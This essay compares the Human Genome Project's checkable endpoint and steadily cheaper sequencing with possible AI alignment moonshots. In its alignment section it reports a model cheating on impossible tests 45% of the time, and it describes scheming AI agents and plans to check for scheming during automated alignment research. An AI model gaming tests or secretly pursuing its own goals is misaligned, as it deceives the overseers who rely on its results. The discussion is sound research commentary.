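# The Human Genome Project as a model for alignment moonshots: a checkable goal and an improving tool

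## The Human Genome Project and the comparison with alignment research

The Human Genome Project was an international research programme that determined the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. It ran from October 1990 to April 2003. Its planners had told the US Congress to expect it to cost about $3 billion and finish at the end of 2005. It finished more than two years early and, by the official accounting, slightly under budget.

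People who want to start another ambitious programme often cite the Human Genome Project. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* lists it with the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as a standard example. People also make the comparison in research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes spending $150 million over five years on complete wiring diagrams of five small mammals' brains, in the hope that the circuits behind social behaviour will help people design better-behaved AI. The proposal takes the genome project as its model and attributes that project's success to a consortium that set clear milestones, bought sequencing machines on an industrial scale and released the results.

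Whether alignment research could repeat that success depends on what caused it. The usual explanations are a goal that anyone could check, sequencing that kept getting cheaper, and competition from a private company, Celera.

### Genomes, reads and coverage

A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA. A DNA molecule has two strands, each a long chain of four chemical units called bases: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) and cytosine (C). A always pairs with T, and G with C, so the order of bases on one strand determines the order on the other, and biologists can write the molecule as a single line of text. The human genome has about three billion letters, divided among 24 distinct chromosomes. Sequencing a genome means finding the order of its letters.

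No machine of the 1990s could read a chromosome from one end to the other. The project used a method that Frederick Sanger's group in Cambridge had published in 1977. Each run produced one continuous stretch of about 500 letters, called a read, while even a small human chromosome has tens of millions of letters. Cook-Deegan (1991) explained in *The Human Genome Project* that ordinary laboratory work also tended to shear long, fragile strands of DNA, and that biologists could copy only fairly short fragments. So researchers had to sequence pieces and then work out how they fitted together by looking for overlaps.

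Suppose the true sequence is GATTACAGGCTTCAAC, 16 letters long, and the machine reads eight letters at a time. It produces three reads:

- GATTACAG
- TACAGGCT
- GCTTCAAC

The reads GATTACAG and TACAGGCT overlap at TACAG, and TACAGGCT and GCTTCAAC overlap at GCT. Joining the reads at these overlaps recovers all 16 letters of the text. The machine read 24 letters in total, so the coverage, the average number of times it read each letter, is 1.5x.

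Coverage is an average, and because reads land roughly at random, some letters appear in many reads and others in none. At coverage c, the fraction of letters left unread is about e^(−c), which is 37% at 1x and 0.25% at 6x. For the human genome, 6x coverage means some 36 million reads and would still miss around seven million letters. Higher coverage also helps with errors, since a wrong read of a letter can be corrected when several others agree.

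It helps much less with repetition. If the same 2,000-letter passage occurs in two places, a 500-letter read from the middle of it fits both equally well, and more reads like it cannot settle where it belongs. *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), lists highly repetitive DNA among the stretches the project could not resolve. The public project reduced the problem by mapping large fragments of the genome first, then sequencing and assembling each one separately, an approach known as clone-by-clone sequencing.

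### From the first workshops to April 2003

An early meeting took place in Utah in 1984, according to *The international Human Genome Project (HGP) and China's contribution*. In 1985 Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, convened a workshop there on whether to sequence the whole human genome. Charles DeLisi, an official at the US Department of Energy, held another in New Mexico in 1986. The Energy Department was a plausible sponsor because it had studied the effects of radiation on heredity since the 1940s and, unlike the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was used to running very large projects. NIH was reluctant at first, but its director endorsed the idea in early 1987, and Congress funded genome research at both agencies in fiscal year 1988.

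The first promoters of the Human Genome Project wanted little more than the complete sequence. *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of Robert Cook-Deegan's history *The Gene Wars*, describes how a hostile reception in the summer of 1986 led to a broader plan that also included chromosome maps and the genomes of simpler organisms. In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set out similar goals, including the full human sequence. Bruce Alberts chaired the committee, and *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine* lists James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, as a member.

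The project formally began on 1 October 1990, with Watson leading the NIH effort. In 1992 he lost the post after a dispute with the NIH director, partly over patents on gene fragments. Donohue and Love, in *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project and Genomics*, describe the project as on a "knife's edge" at that moment, when the director could have cut it back or cancelled it. Francis Collins took over in 1993 and led the project to its end.

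The consortium eventually had 20 sequencing centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China. NIH and the Energy Department paid for the American work, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, led the British part. According to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), five centres produced the most sequence: the Sanger Institute near Cambridge, the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, Washington University in St. Louis, Baylor College of Medicine in Houston and the Energy Department's Joint Genome Institute in California.

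In June 2000 the consortium announced a working draft that covered about 90% of the genome and had some 150,000 gaps. On 14 April 2003 it declared the project complete, with 92% of the genome covered, fewer than 400 gaps and a much lower error rate. A different consortium did not fill the remaining gaps until 2022.

### What the sceptics objected to

The Human Genome Project met a hostile reception in 1986 at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island where molecular biologists gather. Walter Gilbert, a Nobel laureate who had helped to invent DNA sequencing and who favoured the project, told the audience that the world was adding about two million letters of sequence a year. At that rate, the human genome would take more than a thousand years. Gilbert thought ordinary progress might cut this to a hundred, and that a dedicated effort of 30,000 person-years could do far better. At a dollar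 a letter, it would cost about $3 billion. The cost caused an uproar. David Botstein, a geneticist, won loud applause when he warned against indenturing young scientists to a biological Space Shuttle.

David Baltimore, another Nobel laureate, also estimated that the job would take 100 years. Aristides Patrinos, Charles DeLisi and David Galas, three former heads of the Energy Department's biology programme, wrote in *Notes from a Revolution* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017) that this would have been about right if technology had stayed at its 1985 level. Gilbert, an enthusiast, gave the same figure for a world without a special effort. It is therefore unfair to quote Baltimore's estimate as a famous misjudgement, as people now do. Baltimore soon came round to the project and helped win support for it.

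Most of the other objections had nothing to do with speed. The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg wrote in *The Case Against Gene Sequencing* (1987) that the technical problems "likely will be overcome in short order". He objected that so little of the genome codes for proteins that the sequence would be mostly useless, "a sea of drivel" with a few islands of information in it.

Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, started a letter campaign against the Human Genome Project in early 1990. Utz's *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea* recounts that 55 people from 33 institutions wrote to the acting director of NIH, all objecting to the cost. Rechsteiner (1990) calculated that $200 million a year would otherwise pay for a thousand ordinary research grants. More pointedly, he asked in the same letter what anyone could reply if the project's leaders announced after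 15 years that "we're only half-finished".

Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, testified alongside Rechsteiner at a Senate hearing that July. Davis argued that individual laboratories would map and sequence the genome without a central project, which would bring bureaucracy and politics into biology. But in *Yes*, an article in *The Scientist*, he granted that the goal was "as definite and as highly visible as putting a man on the moon", and counted this among the reasons politicians liked it.

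The record does not fit well with the popular story that experts thought sequencing the genome was impossible and were proved wrong. Weinberg and Davis took it for granted that someone would sequence it, but doubted that it was worth a special programme. Baltimore doubted the speed, and Rechsteiner doubted that the project would ever have to stop. Those last two doubts bear most directly on alignment.

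### Alignment, moonshots and automated research

An aligned AI system asked to write a program that passes an impossible set of tests would report that it cannot be done. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figure that its Claude Opus 4.7 instead tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. The worry is that much more capable systems might behave similarly in work that goes beyond passing tests. Bowkis and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which funds research on two problems. *Our priority research areas* describes these as stopping an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even when it attempts them, and building systems that do not attempt them.

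"Moonshot" is a looser word, and participants at a Federation of American Scientists meeting on moonshots found it tired and overhyped. Here, an alignment moonshot is an ambitious and uncertain research programme intended to solve a large part of alignment rather than correct one fault in one model. In 2025 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited such proposals under the heading "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence". It wanted entirely new research agendas for systems more intelligent than people, and warned applicants that the area "has failed to make clear progress".

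The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation, is now pursuing an alignment moonshot. It plans to find explanations, roughly in the physicist's sense, of why a neural network behaves as it does, and to use them to predict how the network will behave in new situations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director put the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

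The same post advertises for an "automation lead", someone to hand as much of ARC's technical work as possible to AI. AI is the improving tool in this comparison. Many people who work on alignment expect it to do a growing share of the research, and Bowkis and colleagues describe the general plan. Developers first build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests. They also check that these agents are not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing their own goal. The agents then help establish that the next, more capable generation is safe, and that generation does the same for its successor. People hand over more of the work each time, until the agents do nearly all of it.

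*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes early "automated alignment researchers", AI agents that each took one known fault, such as deceiving or flattering the user, and tried to train it out of a model. With only about 2,400 training examples, one agent brought an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version's scores on the ten faults the study measured.

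### The comparison as an argument

The case for the genome project as a model has four premises, and each needs a matching premise about alignment. An endpoint here means the stated condition under which a project counts as done.

| | Genome project | Alignment moonshot that relies on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The endpoint was fixed, and outsiders could check whether the project had reached it. | Researchers can state an endpoint for alignment in advance, and outsiders can check it. |
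| 2 | The tool, DNA sequencing, improved quickly while the project ran. | The tool, AI that does research, improves quickly while the programme runs. |
| 3 | The tool's output, letters of sequence, counted directly towards the endpoint. | The output of AI researchers counts directly towards the endpoint. |
| 4 | A rival, Celera, added pressure to finish. | Rivalry between AI developers adds pressure to solve alignment. |
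| So | The project finished early. | An alignment moonshot can finish much sooner than today's pace suggests. |

The premises about the endpoint, the tool and its output only work together. On Gilbert's figures, sequencing three billion letters at two million a year would take 1,500 years. If output instead doubled every year, an assumption used here only for illustration, the total after n years would be 2 × (2^n − 1) million letters, which passes three billion in the eleventh year. An estimate of a century or more can therefore be badly wrong about the finish date even when it is based on an accurate current rate.

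But the calculation assumes that the target stays at three billion letters. If the target grows as fast as the output, the project never gets closer to finishing. The calculation also assumes that every new letter is useful. If the useful share halves each year while total output doubles, useful output stays at two million letters a year, and the job again takes 1,500 years.

For alignment, the quantities in that sum are harder to name. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe comes closest to an endpoint in what they call an overall safety assessment. This is a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, and it also has to show that the risk is low. The tool would produce experiments, code, proofs and arguments, which would have to combine into such an estimate roughly as sequencing reads combine into a chromosome.

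Competition from Celera could affect how much money and how many machines the public project used, and how soon its leaders wanted something to announce, but it could not change the length of the human genome. AI development has several competing companies rather than a single rival to a public project, and they already work on at least part of the alignment problem. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that every leading AI company has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing.

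## How the endpoint was defined and checked

When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners aimed to complete the human sequence by 2005, but their goals did not include an error rate. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), a joint plan by the U.S. Department of Energy and NIH, set targets for only the first five years. These included two kinds of chromosome map, sequencing methods that cost $0.50 a letter, and ten million letters of human sequence, a third of one per cent of the genome.

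In 1988 the National Research Council committee wanted every part of the project to have quantitative goals, according to *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, an account by Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson, three of the NIH staff who ran it. But the project had no numerical standard for the quality of the sequence until large-scale human sequencing was about to start. In spring 1996 a workshop recommended at most one error in 10,000 letters. Early the next year the heads of the sequencing centres met in Bermuda and adopted that rate "for most sequence", according to the *Summary of the Report of the Second International Strategy Meeting* (1997). They also agreed to check in the laboratory that each stretch had been put together correctly, and set a long-term goal of no gaps.

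The project's standard allowed one error in 10,000 letters. Two people's DNA differs at roughly one letter in 1,000, and if errors were equally common, a biologist comparing a patient's DNA with the reference could not tell a real difference from a mistake. JASON (1997), a group of scientists that advises the US government, heard a wide range of opinions on the right figure, and noted that centres sometimes argued about error rates when their real disagreement was about something else. By its rough estimates, one error in 100 was good enough for finding genes, while comparing people's DNA needed one in 10,000 outside the genes and one in 40,000 inside them. The project's standard was therefore far stricter than finding genes required, but somewhat too loose for comparing DNA inside genes. It was a compromise between usefulness and cost, and another committee could reasonably have chosen differently.

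### The goals and the results

In April 2003 NHGRI announced the end of the project under the line "All Goals Achieved" and supported the claim with a table, which is restated below in plainer words.

| Area | Goal | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | A marker every 2 to 5 centimorgans (600 to 1,500 markers) | A marker every centimorgan (3,000 markers) | September 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 markers | 52,000 markers | October 1998 |
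| Human sequence | 95% of the gene-containing part, at 99.99% accuracy | 99% of the gene-containing part, at 99.99% accuracy | April 2003 |
| Capacity and cost | 500 million finished letters a year, under $0.25 each | Over 1,400 million a year, under $0.09 each | November 2002 |
| Human variation | 100,000 mapped single-letter differences | 3.7 million | February 2003 |
| Gene identification | Full-length DNA copies of gene messages, no number given | 15,000 | March 2003 |
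| Model organisms | Complete genomes of a bacterium, yeast, a roundworm and a fruit fly | All four, plus drafts of others, including mouse and rat | April 2003 |
| Functional analysis | "Develop genomic-scale technologies" | Four technologies | 1994 to 2002 |

A genetic map orders markers by how often parents pass them on together. Its unit, the centimorgan, corresponds to about a million letters of DNA. A physical map places markers by their position along the DNA. The 1990 plan called for a physical marker every 100,000 letters, which gives the target of 30,000 markers for a genome of three billion letters.

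Most of these rows are hard to dispute. The goals for gene identification and functional analysis are softer, because neither has a number, and it is hard to see how a programme could fail to "develop technologies". The table also omits the 1990 plan's target of about 600 research trainees a year by the fifth year. Three years later, *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, by Collins and Galas, the heads of the two agencies' genome programmes, replaced that target with general encouragement. It called the number "unattainable" because the universities could not train so many people across disciplines. So the project met all the goals still in force in 2003, which is a slightly weaker claim than the headline.

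The sequence was the centre of the project, and its row in the table has two numbers that someone had to measure, the share of the genome sequenced and the accuracy of the sequence.

### Scoring a single letter

A sequencing machine of the 1990s produced a trace, a series of coloured peaks with one peak for each letter. Some peaks were sharp and some ran together. A program called phred, which came out of Phil Green's group, turned the trace into letters and gave each one an estimated probability P of being wrong. It reported that probability as a score:

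Q = −10 log₁₀(P)

For a clear peak with an error probability (P) of 0.001, the base-10 logarithm of P is −3 and the score is 30. A blurred peak with P = 0.05 scores 13. Each additional ten points means a tenfold drop in the chance of error, so the project's standard of one error in 10,000 corresponds to a score of 40.

A 500-letter read that scores 20 throughout contains about five wrong letters. If two such reads agree at a position and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000, which gives the position a score of 40. But errors are often not independent, because certain patterns of letters cause errors every time the same chemistry is used. The International Human Genome Consortium's *Standard Finishing Practices and Annotation of Problem Regions* (2001) therefore called for laboratories to read both strands of the DNA or use a second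 chemistry, unless the letters already had a phred score of 30.

The score also gave the project a common way to count output. When NIH staff first asked the centres how much they had sequenced, every centre counted differently. NIH and the Wellcome Trust then decided to credit a laboratory only with letters that met the standard of one error in 10,000 and were already in a public database. Because the two funders paid for most of the work, their rule became the standard for the whole project. From 1999 NIH also wrote each centre's production goals into its award. According to Guyer and colleagues, staff could raise funding mid-grant for a centre that did well, or cut it for one that fell behind.

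A phred score is a laboratory's estimate of the quality of its own data. It doesn't measure whether the assembled reads are in the right order.

### Centres that checked each other

In spring 1997 nine American groups tried a more independent check. Each group handed over the raw data for two finished clones, each a copy of one large DNA fragment grown in bacteria. Two other laboratories reassembled each clone's sequence from the data and counted the differences between their version and the published one. The two laboratories seldom found exactly the same errors, but they could usually tell good work from bad.

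In a second round that autumn, the checkers also resequenced doubtful spots. *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* (Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues, 1999) reports results for 36 clones, using the harsher of the two checkers' verdicts for each. Twenty-two had fewer than one error in 10,000 letters. Ten had up to twice the error rate the standard allowed, and one had a higher rate that was still below one in 2,000. The other three had more than one error in 2,000 letters and contained almost half of all the single-letter errors in the exercise. In the other 33 clones, the checkers found 120 discrepancies in 1.59 million letters, about one in 13,000.

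On these figures, more than a third of the clones that laboratories had called finished did not meet the standard. This was awkward for the centres, but it showed that work could fail the check. The check was also useful because more than half of the single-letter errors appeared to be slips by human editors, which a second look at the existing data corrected.

Felsenfeld and colleagues admitted that the exchanges took an enormous amount of work from centres already at full capacity and could not reveal gaps between one clone and the next. Four of the clones had pieces missing or in the wrong place.

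Laboratories could check for errors of that last kind with a cheaper test, which the Bermuda meeting had required. Each restriction enzyme cuts DNA wherever a particular short pattern of letters occurs. A laboratory can use the written sequence to predict how long the fragments will be, then measure the real fragments and compare. An enzyme that recognises a six-letter pattern cuts a 40,000-letter piece about ten times. A wrong letter shows up if it removes a cutting site from the written sequence or adds a false one.

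JASON worked out how much such a test can detect. With five enzymes, a piece of that size has the equivalent of 600 to 700 positions at which an error would change the fragments. If there are 700 and the test accepts any sequence with at most one discrepancy, a sequence with one error in 100 letters would produce seven discrepancies on average and pass less than 1% of the time. But a sequence with one error in 1,000 letters, ten times the error rate the project allowed, would produce 0.7 on average and pass 84% of the time. Fragment lengths could expose a badly assembled clone, but only more sequencing could confirm that a sequence met the accuracy standard.

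### The audit of the finished sequence

When the project was nearly over, laboratories had independently verified fewer than five million letters of the human sequence, under 0.2% of it. NHGRI then asked a Stanford group for a much larger audit. *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence*, by Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues, describes how they checked 197 finished clones from seven centres, totalling 34 million letters. They sequenced each clone again to three or four times coverage, combined the new reads with the old to build the best version they could, and compared it with what the centre had submitted.

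The auditors found 636 wrong letters. Of the 197 clones, 184 had less than one error in 10,000 letters and 59 had no detectable error at all. After weighting each centre by its share of the genome, the auditors expected about nine wrong letters per million, roughly a tenth of what the standard allowed. They separately counted larger mistakes, in which at least 50 letters in a row were wrong, and expected one in every six million letters. If that rate held everywhere, the finished genome would contain nearly 500 of them.

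It is uncertain whether the standard held everywhere. The auditors drew their clones from 2001 and the first half of 2002, and warned that work from the beginning and end of the project probably had more errors. Error rates differed sixfold between centres. The seven centres in the full audit had produced 55% of the sequence. Another 39% came from the Sanger Institute and from the Joint Genome Institute with its Stanford partner, which only swapped 38 clones and checked them by computer. Nobody surveyed the remaining 6%. Schmutz and colleagues also noted that the centres' quality thresholds had moved up and down with production goals.

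The auditors were also not strictly outsiders, since Stanford's genome centre belonged to the consortium. Even so, the sample was large, and errors would have to be ten times more common in the rest of the genome for the project to have missed its standard, which the audit gives no reason to suspect.

### Why the centres released their data every day

This checking depended on laboratories sharing their data before publication, which was not the norm in biology. They agreed to do so at the first Bermuda meeting, in February 1996. yourgenome's *How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible?* lists three rules, now known as the Bermuda Principles. All human sequence from the project would go into the public domain, and would do so within 24 hours. Each centre would also tell the Human Genome Organisation, an international coordinating body, which parts it intended to sequence.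 The 24-hour rule applied to assembled stretches of 2,000 letters or more.

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the data sharing in the Bermuda Principles to biologists who studied a nematode worm and had shared unfinished data since the 1970s for practical reasons. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led the sequencing of the worm, brought the practice to the human genome. The principles were also partly a stand against gene patents, which is how people often remember them.

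Laboratories declared which regions they intended to sequence and deposited their data daily, partly to coordinate their work. In early 1996 about 99% of the human genome was still unsequenced, and laboratories in several countries could easily have spent years on the same stretch. The declarations and deposits showed everyone what others had done and what was left. But a centre could abuse the system by claiming a region, making slow progress and keeping others out, and NIH staff eventually had to write rules for giving up such claims.

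The other reason was quality, since a checker needs the traces as well as the final letters. Felsenfeld and colleagues called access to the raw files "an absolute prerequisite" for any independent measure. Daily release also removed the usual protection against bad data, because no referee could read millions of letters before they went online. The exchanges had to provide that protection instead.

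Maxson Jones and colleagues describe the principles as "aspirational and flexible in implementation". German, French and Japanese policies on patents and commercial use conflicted with them. Countries that wanted to stay in the consortium eventually accepted the principles, partly because NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the human sequencing.

### Draft and finished sequence

The working draft of June 2000 was very different from the sequence of April 2003, though politicians celebrated the draft more loudly. The draft covered 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome, compared with 99% in 2003, and had about 150,000 gaps, compared with fewer than 400. The order of many neighbouring pieces in the draft was unknown, and only a little over a quarter of what it covered was in finished form.

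NHGRI also reported the length of the unbroken stretch of sequence containing each letter, averaged over all letters. It was 81,900 letters in the draft and 27,332,000 in the finished version, about 334 times as long. Averaging over letters gives long stretches more weight than averaging over stretches. If 100 letters are in three stretches of 10, 10 and 80, the average over stretches is 33, but the average over letters is 66 because 80 of the letters are in the longest stretch. This measure is useful to a biologist who picks a place in the genome and wants to know how far they can read in either direction. In the draft, they would typically reach the end of a stretch after a gene or two.

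Before committing to the draft in 1998, the centres showed draft-quality data to biologists, who found it fairly useful, though less so than the sequence the project had promised. That fits JASON's estimate that a gene hunter can tolerate one error in 100 letters.

### How fixed was the endpoint?

The 1990 planners said they would review their goals every year, and their five-year plan lasted only three years. Collins and Galas replaced it in 1993 because better methods had made the maps easier to make than expected. They made identifying genes an explicit goal and asked for 80 million letters of sequence across all organisms by September 1998. Laboratories had finished about 290 million by October 1998.

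In the 1998 revision, the agencies moved the deadline for the finished sequence from 2005 to the end of 2003 and added the working draft as a milestone for 2001, partly in response to Celera. Guyer and colleagues recall that nearly everyone accepted the draft only on condition that the project kept its commitment to a finished sequence. It did, and work continued for three more years after the ceremony in 2000.

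Apart from those concerning trainees, the revisions up to this point had made the project harder or faster. The accuracy standard did not change between 1996 and 2003.

The project's standard for gaps loosened over time. In 1997 the long-term goal was no gaps. By 2001 the consortium had rules for stretches that its laboratories could not read. If a short pattern repeated so many times that nobody could count the copies, the laboratory had to anchor both ends in unique sequence, estimate the length, join the ends and label the stretch "unresolved tandem repeat". The clone then counted as finished. The centres did not agree on how to record other gaps, and the consortium expected the details of its rules to keep changing. By 2003 a "finished" sequence could still have gaps, but only ones that the technology of the day could not reliably resolve.

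The project also left out whole regions. About 7% of the genome is heterochromatin, tightly packed DNA that consists largely of long repeats and contains few known genes. It includes the centromeres, the narrow points where a chromosome's two arms meet. The reference genome had long runs of the letter N, for "unknown", in place of the centromeres, and it lacked the short arms of five chromosomes, as Lab Manager describes. Because of these regions, the project could report 99% of the gene-containing part but only had 92% of the whole genome. The number of gaps is also misleading, because only 33 of the 341 gaps that remained in 2004 were heterochromatin, but they contained seven-eighths of the missing letters.

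The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, named after the caps at the two ends of a chromosome, filled in the missing 8% or so in 2022. It used newer machines whose reads were long enough to span the repeats. When the consortium released an earlier version of its sequence, the UCSC Genomics Institute's *The (near) complete sequence of a human genome* said that amid the pomp of 2001 "it was easy to miss" that the genome was unfinished.

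There is a good case that the project limited its scope sensibly rather than redefining success. More sequencing with 500-letter reads would not have resolved the long repeats, and both draft papers of 2001 disclosed that they covered only the gene-containing part. The project was also allowed to leave out unreadable regions only within a limit, since it had to finish 95% of the gene-containing part whatever the difficulties. That allowed about 144 million missing letters there, and about 28 million were missing at the end.

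The stated goal became much narrower between 1998 and 2003. The agencies' 1998 plan called for the "complete" human sequence by the end of 2003, with allowance for gaps that nobody could close. The 2003 table gives the goal as 95% of the gene-containing part. If "complete" is taken literally, the Human Genome Project never reached its endpoint, and other people reached it 17 years after the 2005 deadline. In 2003 nobody could have said when that would happen. Powledge, in *Human genome project complete*, wrote that the sequence was not completely complete "and perhaps never will be".

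The project's leaders stopped where their tool stopped working well, a choice that looks right on scientific grounds and helps to explain why the project finished early. NHGRI acknowledged that the remaining gaps would need individual research projects and new technologies, and said the industrial phase had "reached its natural conclusion". A project that can stop at that point has a much easier endpoint than one whose hardest few per cent are the part that matters.

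### The medical promises

Congress spent billions of dollars on the project for its expected medical benefits, rather than for an accurate sequence in itself. According to the 1990 plan, the project would help doctors understand and eventually treat many of the more than 4,000 genetic diseases. Yet the goals included no treatments, and in 2003 the medical benefits were still mostly ahead. On the day of completion, Collins said that the medical advances "promised from the project" could now speed up. NHGRI could show some progress. Researchers had identified more than 1,400 disease genes, up from fewer than 100 in 1990, though finding a disease gene is still a long way from finding a cure.

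The project could end because its endpoint did not include cures. Robert Weinberg had predicted that most of the sequence would be useless. Even if he had been right, the consortium could still have truthfully declared the sequence finished in April 2003. For the same reason, finishing early is no evidence that the money was well spent, which depends on what people later did with the sequence.

### Four tests of an endpoint

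The genome project's endpoint had four properties that helped its leaders plan the work and know when to stop. The same properties can serve as tests for the endpoint of any other programme.

1. **The amount of work is known.** The genome has about three billion letters, so in early 1999, with 227 million finished, anyone could work out that over 90% remained. The project passes this test only because it left out the heterochromatin, where nobody knew how much work a single centromere would take.

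2. **Outsiders can measure errors.** A laboratory with no stake in a clone could take the public data, sequence the DNA again and count the differences. Most of the people who actually did so worked for other centres in the consortium, but nothing about the method required that.

3. **Partial progress counts.** British, Japanese and American researchers finished chromosome 22 in 1999. It would have remained finished, and useful, if Congress had cancelled everything else the next day.

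4. **Completion does not depend on later events.** The number of errors in the sequence of April 2003 was already settled in April 2003, even though the auditors published their estimate a year later. Had the endpoint been that the sequence would lead to cures, or that no one would ever come to harm through relying on it, the consortium could not have known on that day whether it had finished.

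## How sequencing became cheaper

The Human Genome Project used Sanger sequencing throughout. Laboratories and instrument makers kept the basic chemistry but made the method much faster and cheaper by removing one expense or delay after another.

### How Sanger sequencing works

Sanger sequencing copies a piece of DNA many times and stops each copy at a random point. The lengths of the stopped copies reveal the order of the letters.

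A laboratory first makes many identical copies of the DNA fragment it wants to read, usually by growing it in bacteria, and separates the two strands. It then adds a primer, a short piece of DNA that attaches to a known sequence next to the unknown one, and a polymerase, the kind of enzyme cells use to copy DNA. The polymerase builds a matching strand one letter at a time, starting at the primer.

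The laboratory also supplies the loose letters that the polymerase adds to each strand. A few of these are terminators, which are chemically changed so that no other letter can attach after them. When the polymerase happens to add a terminator, that strand stops growing.

Suppose the complete new strand reads GATTACA. In a tube with terminators only for A, strands can stop after two, five or seven letters (GA, GATTA and GATTACA). Strands can stop after three or four letters in the T tube, six in the C tube, and one in the G tube. Sorting all the strands by length and noting which tube each came from gives the sequence G, A, T, T, A, C, A.

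To sort the strands by length, the laboratory loads the four mixtures into neighbouring lanes of a gel and applies an electric field. DNA has a negative charge, so the strands move towards the positive end, and shorter ones travel faster. In the original version, a radioactive label on the strands left dark bands on X-ray film, and a person read the letters from the bands.

Reads are short because the gel has to separate strands that differ by one letter. A strand of 11 letters is 10% longer than one of 10, but a strand of 501 is only 0.2% longer than one of 500, so as strands get longer, the bands eventually run together. By the end of the project the machines could produce reads of almost 1,000 letters, but according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, the centres settled on about 500 as the best compromise between cost and scientific use.

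### What each improvement removed

In 1986 Leroy Hood's group at the California Institute of Technology replaced the radioactive label with four fluorescent dyes, one for each letter. All four reactions could share a lane, so a gel could hold four times as many samples. A laser and a detector near the bottom of the gel recorded the colours as the strands passed, so labs no longer had to wait for film to be exposed or have a person read it. Applied Biosystems, a Californian company, soon sold a machine that worked this way.

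Sequencing machines in the early and mid-1990s still used slab gels, thin sheets of gel between two glass plates. A technician had to clean the plates, pour the gel, wait for it to set and load the samples. Samples could drift sideways as they ran, so software had to work out which lane each signal belonged to, and people had to correct its mistakes.

Capillary machines removed most of that labour. They ran each sample through its own hair-thin glass tube, so it could not drift into another sample's lane. The ABI 3700 from Applied Biosystems had 96 of these tubes, refilled them between runs and loaded the samples by robot, so it could run overnight with little attention. Thin tubes also lose heat quickly, which allowed higher voltages and shorter runs. Amersham, a British company, sold a competing machine.

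The new machines were fresh off the production line in 1999 and performed poorly for the first few months of large-scale use, according to Collins, Morgan and Patrinos (2003) in *The Human Genome Project: Lessons from Large-Scale Biology*. By January 2000, however, the project's 20 centres were together sequencing 1,000 letters a second, day and night, enough to read the equivalent of the whole genome every 35 days. In the mid-1980s, even the best-equipped laboratories had managed only about 1,000 letters a day. The average centre was therefore producing more than 4,000 times as much, but it also had far more staff, machines and money, so the cost per letter had fallen by much less.

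Better enzymes and dyes reduced the number of failed reads. Early polymerases incorporated some terminators more readily than others, which made the peaks in a trace uneven, and a small peak next to a tall one was easy to miss. Biochemists altered the enzymes to make the peaks more even. They also found polymerases that withstood near-boiling temperatures, so a laboratory could start with less DNA and copy it repeatedly by heating and cooling the tube. A failed read costs almost as much as a good one, so raising the share of usable reads from 60% to 90%, for example, cuts the cost of a usable read by a third at the same prices.

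Software removed another delay, since phred's quality scores meant that people no longer had to judge every trace by eye. A companion program, phrap, used the scores to assemble the reads. A typical clone of 150,000 letters at 6x coverage needs 1,800 reads, so there are 1.6 million possible pairs to check for overlaps. Where two overlapping reads differed, phrap could favour the letter with the better score, which left human editors with fewer differences to resolve.

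The remaining savings came from running laboratories more like factories. John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre, recalled that "at first everyone did everything", until it became clear that specialised staff were faster and made fewer mistakes. The geneticist Richard Myers and several colleagues visited a Motorola mobile phone factory in Illinois to see how an assembly line worked. Myers recalls in Schloss's *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that the factory checked quality at each of 30 or 40 steps and stopped the line when something failed.

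Small improvements in the success rate of each step make a large difference in a long process. If each of 30 steps succeeds 98% of the time, only 55% of samples get through all of them. Raising the success rate of each step to 99% brings 74% through. Checking samples at every step also lets a laboratory discard bad ones before spending money on the remaining steps.

### The official cost curve

NHGRI's graph of the falling cost of sequencing a human genome is one of the best-known images in biology. The institute has collected cost reports from the centres it funds since October 2001. From these it works out the cost of a million letters of raw sequence, meaning reads that nobody has yet assembled, and then estimates the cost of a genome:

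cost per genome = cost per million letters × 3,000 × coverage

NHGRI estimates the cost of sequencing a human genome by multiplying the cost per million letters by 3,000, the genome's size in millions of letters, and then by 6, because it assumes 6x coverage for Sanger reads. In September 2001 a million letters cost $5,292, so the estimate for a genome was $95.3 million. In March 2003, a month before the project ended, a million letters cost $2,986 and the estimate was $53.8 million.

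| Date | Machines | Cost per million letters | Assumed coverage | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Sanger, capillary | $5,292 | 6x | $95.3 million |
| March 2003 | Sanger, capillary | $2,986 | 6x | $53.8 million |
| October 2007 | Sanger, capillary | $397 | 6x | $7.1 million |
| January 2008 | 454 | $102 | 10x | $3.1 million |
| October 2008 | Illumina and SOLiD | $3.81 | 30x | $343,000 |
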